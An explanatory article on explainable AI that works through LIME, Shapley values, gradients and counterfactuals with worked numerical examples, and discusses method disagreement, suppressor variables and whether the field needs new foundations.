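# Can Explainable AI Be Repaired, or Does It Need a New Foundation?

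## What post-hoc explanations are and what the dispute is about

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. Those people may be the engineers who build a model, the doctors or loan officers who use it, or the patients and applicants whose cases it helps decide. Most XAI methods use a separate procedure to probe a finished model and produce an account of its behaviour, such as a list of the inputs that most influenced one decision. Researchers call this account a post-hoc explanation. They have published hundreds of methods for producing such explanations, but they still disagree about what the results mean and whether anyone should rely on them.

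### Models, features and black boxes

A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm changes the parameters until the function's outputs fit a large collection of examples. The function's inputs are called features. They could be income, age and past defaults for a model that scores loan applications, pixels for one that sorts photographs, or words for one that sorts documents.

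Some trained models are easy to read. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the weight on income shows how income affects the score. A deep neural network passes the features through many layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear step between layers, and every output depends jointly on millions of parameters or more. An engineer can print every parameter and still be unable to explain why the model turned an applicant down. Such a model is called a black box because people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation in between.

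One response is to build an interpretable model instead. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a "glass-box" model, whose decision logic the designer specifies openly and keeps small enough for a person to understand. A short decision tree is an example. The other response is to keep the black box and explain it afterwards. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

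### LIME and the Shapley value

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), one of the best-known post-hoc methods. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to run the model, regardless of the model's internal structure.

Suppose a classifier has filed an internet newsgroup post under "atheism" rather than "Christianity", and a user wants to know which words made the difference. LIME makes many copies of the post, deleting a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It gives each copy a weight, $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the copy's distance from the original post and $\sigma$ is a chosen width, so a copy missing two words counts for more than one missing forty. It then fits a linear model to the weighted results, limiting how many words can have a non-zero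 coefficient. This linear model is called a proxy model, and it is meant to match the classifier only on texts close to the original post. Its coefficients are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means that the word pushed the classifier towards "atheism".

When Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a real classifier, the explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. The classifier had scored 94% on held-out test data. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would be useless elsewhere. This is about the strongest case for post-hoc explanation, because the explanation pointed to a fault that the accuracy score did not show, and a developer could confirm it by counting words in the data.

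The same paper acknowledges two limits of LIME. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear proxy. The units used in the explanation can also be unsuitable. For images, LIME switches patches of the picture on and off, but no list of patches can explain a model that labels a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is sepia.

LIME also leaves the distance, the width and the cap to judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set out to remove that discretion with a method called SHAP, which they based on the Shapley value. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff or cost among the players who produced it. In XAI the features are the players, and the model's output is the sum to divide. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, feature $i$ receives

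$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the value of the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. In words: put the features in a random order, switch them on one at a time, credit each with the change in output it causes, and average the credit over all possible orders.

A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so "absent" needs a definition. The simplest definition gives each absent feature a fixed stand-in value, called the baseline. For example, the model $f = x_1x_2 + x_1$ outputs 2 at the input $(1,1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$. With two features, there are two orders to average over.

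| Order of switching on | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The term $x_1$ contributes 1, which is credited entirely to $x_1$. The product $x_1x_2$ contributes another 1 only when both features are present, so the average splits it evenly between them. The summation property holds because the two features' credits add up to 2, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

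With a baseline of $(0,1)$, however, $x_1$ receives 2 and $x_2$ receives nothing, because $x_2$ no longer differs from its baseline value. Both answers are calculated correctly, but they compare the input with different baselines, and the model does not determine which comparison a user should want. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that, for linear models, a baseline of all zeros can give counterintuitive credits because the meaning of zero for a feature is often arbitrary.

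Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ differently, as the model's expected output given the actual values of the features in $S$. They also proved that, among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley values meet three conditions. The explanation matches the model's output at the input, absent features get nothing, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's hand-picked settings break at least one of these conditions, so Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values. Exact computation remains difficult because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice software estimates the values from samples.

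### Gradients and counterfactuals

For neural networks, using the gradient takes less computation. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes very slightly; in the example above, it is 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. A saliency map is a picture that shows the size of the gradient at every pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed these maps for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

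Gradients fail where a function has levelled off, because a feature that contributed to the output then has a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients to fix this. For each feature, the method accumulates the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies the result by the feature's change from its baseline value. In the worked example, this also gives 1.5 and 0.5.

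All the methods so far are feature attributions, since each gives every feature a number. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a changed input that would have produced a different output. In the standard illustration, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 did not get a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000.

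### From a research programme to a quarrel about the field

XAI became a field under that name largely through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agency formulated its programme in 2015 and invited proposals in August 2016. The call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), presents the problem as a side effect of machine learning's success. Early AI systems reasoned with readable symbols and could print a trace of their steps. Machine learning replaced them because it worked better, but the trace was lost. The agency had in mind users such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to act on an algorithm's recommendation.

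DARPA listed three possible strategies: neural networks that learn more explainable internal features, interpretable models, and "model induction", which experiments on any model as a black box (DARPA's example was LIME). According to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, work began in May 2017 with 11 teams building systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. By the programme's last year, its user studies had involved about 12,700 participants. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek reported for the agency that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter.

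The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, added to the demand for explanations. Many commentators read it as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but Wachter and colleagues argued that no such legally binding right existed.

Early criticism targeted single methods and usually came with a fix. Integrated gradients addressed flat gradients, for example, and SHAP addressed LIME's arbitrary settings. Later work criticized the fixes too. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that researchers were computing several different quantities under the name of the Shapley value, with very different results, so the uniqueness theorem no longer singled out one answer. Criticism then extended to the whole class of methods. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*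 (2022) criticized their use in situations where the parties have opposed interests. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that the approach "rests on a flawed premise", because a separate mechanism approximates a system's outputs and has no formal connection to how the system reached them.

Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These figures are rough, because a language model classified the papers and its agreement with the researchers, 88%, was measured on only 25 answers. Even so, considerable classification error would not close the gap between the two figures.

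### Three positions and a test

Those who favour **repair** think the present methods are basically sound but need better estimates, better baselines or more careful use. Lundberg and Lee's treatment of LIME is the model for this work, and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) continues it by examining what should stand in for an absent feature. This side also includes philosophical defenders of current practice. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) replies to critics who call such explanations "fool's gold", and *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers worries about approximation and confirmation bias in scientific uses. Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners gives them some support, since 26 said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly. But 15 said that not knowing how to check an explanation's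 quality was a difficulty, which makes the first number hard to interpret, and people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond.

Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves argue for **redefinition**. They would keep developing methods but give priority to stating what each explanation is for and how to tell if it has failed. Deep learning also did very well ahead of its theory, but they argue that it had accuracy on shared benchmarks to show which ideas worked, and that XAI has no comparable signal. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) take a similar position in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treating an explanation as a summary statistic of a function that is useful only if someone can say which question it answers. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, makes the most demanding proposal of this sort, that a correct explanation is whatever the true causal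 model of the system implies and that researchers should be trying to find that model.

Advocates of **replacement** would give up post-hoc explanation, at least as a way to earn users' trust. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want experts to verify outputs instead, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. The camps overlap, since Rudin also co-wrote the paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, and Karimi co-wrote the one by Afroogh and colleagues.

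Separating conceptual faults from computational ones helps in judging between these positions. A fault is conceptual if it would remain even if the method were computed perfectly. If LIME picks out different words on two runs because it drew different random copies, the fault is computational, since drawing more copies would fix it.

In a contrasting example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model takes inputs $x$ and $y$ and returns $y^2$, ignoring $x$. In nearly all the data $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, but in one very rare case both are 5. For that case, the version of the Shapley value based on conditional expectations gives $x$ and $y$ equal credit, about 11.25 each, because knowing that $x$ is 5 reveals that $y$ is 5. The computation is exact, but the explanation credits a feature the model never uses. The conditional version also gave credit to the seven of ten features that a linear model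 of diabetes progression ignored. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature could draw the wrong conclusion from such numbers.

A conceptual fault in one method may be fixable. The baseline version of the Shapley value gives an unused feature exactly zero credit, though it requires choosing a baseline. Even then, exact methods can disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input $(1,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives half to each feature. Both satisfy the summation property, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective". Choosing between them requires deciding what the credit is supposed to measure, which more computing power cannot settle.

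## What question an explanation is meant to answer

The right measure of credit depends on what the user wants to know, even for a function as simple as $f = x_1 + x_2^3$. At the input $(1, 0.9)$, the output is 1.729. With a baseline of zero, the exact Shapley values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0.729 for $x_2$, which puts $x_1$ first. The exact gradients are 1 for $x_1$ and $3 \times 0.9^2 = 2.43$ for $x_2$, which puts $x_2$ first.

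The Shapley values and the gradients differ because they describe different changes to the input. The Shapley values here give the fall in output when one feature returns to zero. The gradients give the response to a small change. Adding 0.01 to $x_1$ raises the output by 0.01, while adding 0.01 to $x_2$ raises it by about 0.025. Suppose $f$ is a credit score. The Shapley values explain why an applicant's score is higher than that of someone with zeros in both fields, and the gradients show which small improvement would raise it fastest. If software prints either list under the heading "feature importance", the applicant can't tell which of these questions it answers.

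Critics say this kind of confusion is normal in XAI because researchers built the methods before anyone had said what a correct explanation would be.

### One function, several kinds of change

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a linear function to the model around one input. They differ in the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs on which the linear function has to match the model, and in the loss, which is the formula that scores a mismatch. Five common methods give the following credits when applied to the example.

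| Method | How the input changes | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A very small nudge | 1 | 2.43 |
| SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) | Random shifts, here with a standard deviation of 0.5 | 1 | 3.18 |
| Gradient × input | A slight shrinking towards zero | 1 | 2.19 |
| Integrated gradients | Shrinking all the way to zero | 1 | 0.729 |
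| Shapley value | Features switched to zero in every combination | 1 | 0.729 |

Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. If no linear function matches the model everywhere, then a linear explanation that fits closely in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other. Asking for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood is therefore futile. They suggest, as a minimum requirement for choosing between methods, that a method should exactly recover any model that is linear. This is a reasonable sanity check, but people rarely need a post-hoc explanation of a linear model, and passing the check is little evidence that a method works on the models they do need explained.

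### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how much this matters in practice in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists minded when the methods gave different top features, or gave them a different order or sign, but not when only the raw numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP report different quantities. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

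The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those that also have the same rank in both. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that uses a LIME-style regression) and four gradient-based methods on four datasets: records of criminal defendants from the COMPAS risk-scoring system, German credit applications, news sentences and photographs.

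For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news sentences, rank agreement over the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, the results depended on what the methods scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

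Most of this disagreement is conceptual, and more computation would not have removed it. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing. The COMPAS data has only seven features, so they could also calculate the Shapley values exactly from all 128 subsets.

The results on the two tabular datasets also fit the analysis by Han and colleagues. Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both shift the input, agreed strongly with each other. So did gradient × input and integrated gradients, which both shrink the input towards zero. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The fit is worse on photographs, where the gradient methods all disagreed with one another. This may be because a network's output varies so sharply from pixel to pixel that the width of the neighbourhood matters as well as its type.

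Krishna and colleagues suggested that disagreement may grow with the complexity of the model because complexity makes it harder to find "the true explanation". Four months later, two of those colleagues, Han and Lakkaraju, co-wrote a paper arguing that no explanation is universally best.

Explanation methods still disagree, even with newer software. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. But LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The rank correlation across the eight shared features was 0.43, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few features.

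Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half of them academics, to choose between conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. The participants picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements where it appeared and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying because a main use of explanations is to discover that a model relies on something it should not, and people who reject explanations that look odd will tend to reject evidence of this.

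According to the paper's summary, 86% of responses showed practitioners either using arbitrary rules of thumb or not knowing how to resolve disagreements. That was 12 of the 14 participants who had encountered the problem at work. With so small a sample, the figure is better evidence that there is no standard procedure than of how many practitioners lack one.

One proposed repair is to report more about how an explanation was produced. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace the differences between methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, which neighbourhood counts as local, and what quantity to pass back through a network's layers. They call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed" and offer a ten-item checklist for stating the choices. Such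 a checklist would have spared the two loan applicants some confusion, but the lender would still have had to decide which comparison to show them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a different repair: training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This makes the amount of disagreement adjustable, but it changes the model and does not establish what the methods now agree on.

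### Methods before definitions

The complaint that XAI lacks a well-defined problem predates these measurements. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in 2018 that better algorithms and experiments cannot rescue a field whose problem formulation is flawed. Freiesleben and König (2023) quote this argument in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* and describe what they regard as the typical XAI paper. Such a paper opens with the statement that models are black boxes and that people need explanations for trust or debugging. It then presents some formalism, followed by attractive pictures that highlight what the reader would expect, and ends with a benchmark that the researchers devised themselves and on which their new method performs best.

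Freiesleben and König object that the benchmark has no ground truth. Photographs in a classifier's test set come with labels, so anyone can count the errors, but they don't come with correct explanations of what the classifier did. Researchers therefore choose a mathematical property, optimize their method for it, and use it to score rival methods that were designed for something else. Freiesleben and König would start from the purpose of an explanation. If it is supposed to help developers debug models, the test is whether developers who have it find more bugs.

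They also warn that purposes conflict, even for a single type of explanation. For example, a counterfactual meant to help a rejected applicant succeed next time should leave out age, since nobody can become younger. But if it is meant to help the applicant contest the decision, it should include age, because a decision that depends on age may be discriminatory.

In *XAI is in trouble*, Weber, Johs and colleagues (2024) list four problems: disagreement about the field's scope, imprecise and little-used definitions, doubtful motivations, and limited and inconsistent evaluation. They suspect these stem from the difficulty of interdisciplinary work and a lack of scientific rigour. That diagnosis is more hopeful than Lipton's, since stricter reviewing could improve rigour without any new theory. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) want researchers to define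 the problem formally before proposing a method for it.

### Explanations as statistics of functions

Bordt and colleagues give the most precise account of what is missing. A statistic reduces a complicated object to a few numbers, as the mean reduces a list of incomes to one. They define a statistic of a function as a rule

$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k$$

which takes a model $f$, a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and a particular input $x$, and returns $k$ numbers. SHAP, LIME and gradients all fit this definition. So do a model's error rate on new data and the standard measures of fairness. Being a statistic is therefore no achievement. What matters is whether the statistic has an *interpretation*, which in their definition requires that it formalizes an intuitive concept and that the relationship between the two is clear.

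Nobody can prove that a formula captures an informal idea, but Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close. The first is convergence. In the 1930s mathematicians proposed several definitions of a computable function, and these turned out to be equivalent, which suggested that they all captured the same idea. The second is derivation, which means listing the properties that any formalization should have and proving that only one formula has them.

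Counterfactual explanations pass easily because they formalize the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" In the example above, suppose that only one feature may change. Raising the output to 2 requires increasing $x_2$ by 0.1 or $x_1$ by 0.271. Lowering it to 1 requires decreasing $x_1$ by 0.729 or $x_2$ by 0.9. The feature that needs the smaller change depends on the direction, but this is unlikely to mislead a user because each answer specifies the target output. According to Bordt and colleagues, anchors pass too. An anchor is a rule that defines a region of inputs to which the model gives the same label, such as "refuse if income is below £20,000 and there are two past defaults".

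Feature attribution methods are supposed to identify which features were important. Bordt and colleagues argue that they cannot all be formalizing the same concept, because they produce very different results.

This argument shows only that the methods do not share one concept of importance. A single method could still have a clear interpretation. The gradient has one, as the output's rate of change. The Shapley value has one in the example, because $f$ adds a separate term for each feature, so the order in which features are switched on makes no difference. When features interact, the order matters. For $x_1x_2 + x_1$ at $(1,1)$, returning $x_2$ to zero lowers the output by 1, but the Shapley value of $x_2$ is 0.5, an average over the different orders. It is hard to think of a question from a doctor or a loan applicant that this average would answer.

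Defenders of SHAP could reply that Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem is an argument by derivation. The theorem has the right form, but it does not specify how to treat absent features.

Bordt and colleagues draw practical lessons from statistics. The p-value has a correct interpretation, yet scientists often misread it as the probability that a hypothesis is true, so we should expect people to misread SHAP too. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is fair should calculate a fairness measure rather than infer fairness from attributions. "Trust" is probably too broad a concept for any single statistic to formalize. Bordt and colleagues also expect explanations, except counterfactuals, to be useful mainly to people trained in data science.

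A clear question may still have no informative answer. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation adds to the knowledge of a user who already knows which class of functions the model belongs to. Common explanations are uninformative under weak assumptions about the model, but become informative if the user may assume that the model is simple or robust. In the example, the user can use the gradient of 2.43 to predict the output for a slightly larger $x_2$ only if there is reason to believe that the curve does not bend sharply just past 0.9.

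### What the researchers and practitioners reported

For their survey of 617 papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues searched conference abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard papers on other subjects and answer 20 true-or-false questions about each remaining paper. Of the papers surveyed, 77% proposed a new method, 11% claimed a formal definition, 11% reported a user study and 56% reported experiments on faithfulness. Many researchers were therefore testing their explanations without formally stating what an explanation should achieve.

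The team checked 25 answers by hand and found 88% agreement, but a sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The check also covered only about one answer for each of the 20 questions, so it hardly tests the answers about definitions. The figures cover more than post-hoc methods, since half the papers were presented as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanation. Still, the share of papers with a formal definition stayed between 7% and 16% at all six conference meetings, so one unusual year is unlikely to have produced the result.

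The same team surveyed 34 users, about 70% of them academics. The 24 who had used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. People most often chose their method because it was easy to use or well documented (53%) or because it was popular (47%), while 29% cited rigorous research behind it.

About three quarters of the survey's respondents found explanations helpful, although 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. These findings are compatible, because an explanation can be useful even if nobody can say whether it was correct. For example, it can suggest a fault that the user then confirms by other means, as with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup data. But an explanation can also merely give its user a feeling of understanding, and the survey cannot distinguish these two cases. The most common way of checking an explanation, comparing it with expert knowledge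 (44.1%), favours explanations that match what experts already believe.

### The programme and the objections to it

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to work on four connected problems before adding more methods.

An explanation method depends on definitions, though researchers may work them out after building the method. A paper should state what its method explains, to whom and for what use, and should say what the method's adjustable settings mean. For instance, changing LIME's neighbourhood width changes the explanation, but users have no account of what that choice means.

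The properties an explanation needs depend on how it will be used. It usually has to be faithful to the model, but that is rarely enough. For example, a saliency map may correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found on a mammogram, but give no information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

They propose treating every automatic evaluation score as a hypothesis. For example, a researcher who thinks stable explanations are better should show that stability predicts how well people perform a particular task before using it as a substitute for testing people.

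Anyone who applies an explanation method must decide who may change what after seeing an explanation. A developer can retrain a model, while a doctor may only be able to overrule it or ask for a constraint on it.

One of the three objections they consider is that the field is too immature for foundations, because theorems about existing methods would be wasted effort if many of those methods are broken. They reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests that future methods would have to meet, not theorems about present ones. This answers the objection, since researchers cannot tell which methods to discard without some test.

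Another objection is that developing new methods brings useful results sooner than work on foundations does. Moshkovitz and colleagues call this short-sighted and say that good foundations could bring larger and more lasting advances. They offer little evidence for this, and their own respondents reported benefits from methods without foundations.

The remaining objection is the precedent of deep learning, and they reply that deep learning had a measurable standard, accuracy. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account by one of the paper's lead researchers, gives the example of ImageNet, an image-classification contest whose scores computer vision researchers accepted as a sign of progress. Krishna and colleagues' study supports this reply. When methods conflicted, their participants relied on reputation, habit and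 intuition, which gives no reason to expect that better methods will be chosen.

Srinivas hopes that XAI will eventually have a benchmark like ImageNet. Bordt and colleagues doubt that benchmarks can play that role. They point out that nobody would hold a contest to decide whether the mean or the median is the better summary of a distribution, because the two tell people different things. The positions are compatible if researchers first decide what question an explanation should answer. They can then compare two programs that estimate the same Shapley value on speed and accuracy, or two bug-finding methods on the number of bugs found. But it would be pointless to test whether gradients or Shapley values are the better explanation overall, because they answer different questions.

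### Repair or new foundation?

Moshkovitz and colleagues do not ask anyone to stop developing methods, and Srinivas describes some of the problems as "growing pains of a nascent field", but their proposal is better described as a new foundation for the existing tools than as a repair. The fault they identify is conceptual, since no improvement in computing either list of numbers for $x_1 + x_2^3$ would tell a user which list to read. Counterfactuals and gradients would keep modest, clearly stated uses. Shapley values would keep a plain meaning where features act separately but would need a new justification where features interact. Researchers would have to drop the general claim that a method shows "what was important".

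The foundation is still largely missing. Moshkovitz and colleagues say what a good definition of explanation must do but don't supply one, and they call a formal definition the "holy grail" in their list of open problems. Others have proposed candidates, including logical definitions and Karimi's causal one.

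## Features that matter to the model but not to the outcome

Haufe and colleagues propose a partial definition of importance, under which an explanation should mark a feature as important only if the feature has some statistical association with the outcome being predicted. Most popular explanation methods violate this seemingly weak requirement, even on a model with two features and a one-line formula.

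### A feature that only cancels noise

In the simplest example, the feature $X_2$ is independent of the target $Y$, and the other feature is $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model is $f = x_1 + x_2$, because adding $x_2$ cancels the $-X_2$ term in $X_1$ and leaves exactly $Y$.

Suppose $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 5$, so $X_1 = -4$. If both features average zero and we use those averages as the baseline, the Shapley values are $-4$ for $x_1$ and $5$ for $x_2$. They add up to 1, as the summation property requires, but the larger value goes to $x_2$, which on its own carries no information about $Y$.

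Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it suppresses noise in another feature. Suppose $Y$ and $X_2$ are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Then $X_2$ alone explains none of the variance in $Y$, $X_1$ alone explains about 4%, and the two together explain all of it. Using $X_2$ therefore improves the model's predictions, and the explanation correctly shows that the model uses it, but it is a mistake to read the 5 as a finding about $Y$.

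Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a high reading is less remarkable in an old patient than in a young one, and a good model corrects for this. An explanation will then list age among the important features. Because the correction lowers older patients' predicted risk, a doctor might conclude that age protects against the disease.

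The argument began in brain imaging with *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). In one of its simulated examples, a classifier has to distinguish two experimental conditions using two measurement channels. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and the second 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92, but only by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who used these weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place. Keeping only the top-ranked features would not help, because the second channel, a suppressor, ranks first.

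### Which methods break the rule

Haufe and colleagues call their requirement the statistical association property. If $e_j$ is the importance that a method gives to feature $X_j$, the property is

$$e_j \text{ is significantly different from zero} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

where the symbol on the right means "is not independent of". The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A method that gave every feature zero would satisfy it and explain nothing.

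*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how a range of methods behave in a two-feature classification problem with correlated noise. The explanations produced by gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactuals and both the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP all involve the suppressor. So do those from partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through a network. In the example above, with the same standard deviations, some of these methods give the following results.

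| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, or Shapley value with a baseline of zero | −4 | 5 |
| Shapley value with conditional expectations | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Counterfactual: smallest change that brings the output to 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Permutation importance: rise in mean squared error when the feature's values are shuffled | 52 | 50 |

Switching between versions of the Shapley value, which helped with features the model never uses, doesn't help here.

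Deleting a feature to see whether the model gets worse measures how much the model relies on the feature, not whether the feature is associated with the outcome. With $x_2$ set to zero, the model returns $Y - X_2$, so the noise is back and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 25. The test seems to confirm the attribution because the attribution also measures the model's reliance on the feature.

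It is less clear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the brain-imaging examples assumed weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of one resting epilepsy patient, added an artificial signal to some electrodes in half the trials, and trained two kinds of linear classifier to tell the halves apart. Electrodes without the signal ranked too high mainly when the signal was weak, and they seldom reached the top ten. Testing each electrode separately, the usual alternative, also produced false positives when the signal was strong.

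This is evidence against assuming that every large weight is suspect. But it comes from one patient. Noise shared between electrodes creates suppressors, and the researchers placed the signal without regard to which electrodes shared noise. They also concede that it is hard to tell whether a real dataset is one of the safe cases.

### Readable models have the same problem

This problem arises even when the model is not a black box. Anyone can see that the weights in $x_1 + x_2$ are equal. The usual interpretation of a linear model, that a larger weight means a stronger connection with the outcome, fails here even without a post-hoc method.

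Generalized additive models, which many researchers regard as interpretable, replace each weight with a curve and add up the curves' values. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that these curves can also represent suppression. In the blood-pressure example, the curve for age would slope downwards although age and the disease are unrelated.

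This weakens one argument for replacing black boxes with interpretable models. A doctor could follow every step of an interpretable model's arithmetic and still draw a false conclusion about the disease. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that simplicity still has some value, since a model with five features leaves only five to investigate.

### Relating each feature to the output separately

The repair proposed in the brain-imaging paper, known as Pattern, reverses the question. Instead of measuring how the output responds to a feature, it measures how the feature varies with the output across the data. For a linear model, this is the covariance between the two:

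$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_2, f) = \operatorname{Cov}(X_2, Y) = 0$$

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_1, f) = \operatorname{Cov}(Y - X_2,\, Y) = \operatorname{Var}(Y) = 1$$

Pattern assigns zero to the suppressor and the variance of $Y$ to the informative feature. It succeeds because it uses the correlations in the training data, which most attribution methods ignore.

The result holds only if the model removes the noise completely, but many training procedures deliberately shrink weights. If the weight on $x_2$ were 0.8, the output would be $Y - 0.2X_2$ and Pattern would give $X_2$ a score of $-5$. This score describes the model fairly, since its output does vary with $X_2$, but it violates the statistical association property.

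Pattern can also credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the data includes a second, noisier measurement of $Y$, and the model gives it a weight of zero. This measurement's covariance with the output is still 1, the same as for $X_1$. Sundararajan and Najmi objected to conditional Shapley values because they can credit unused features, and an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could object to Pattern for the same reason. Pattern is therefore better seen as a measure of how features covary with the output than as a corrected measure of what the model uses.

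PatternGAM, by Clark and colleagues, extends the idea to additive models. It takes the covariance between each feature's curve and the model's total. Because the curves can have arbitrary scales, it also fits a separate logistic regression to each one, which shrinks curves that predict nothing on their own. The paper reports significant improvements over popular attribution methods on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images whose informative pixels are known.

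Slides on the work from 2026 describe a model that predicts deaths from hospital records. Clark and colleagues found that the model used one feature that was uninformative about mortality and did not use another that was predictive on its own. It also used a somewhat informative feature in the opposite direction to that feature's own association with death. Neither the curves nor the PatternGAM scores alone would have revealed all of this.

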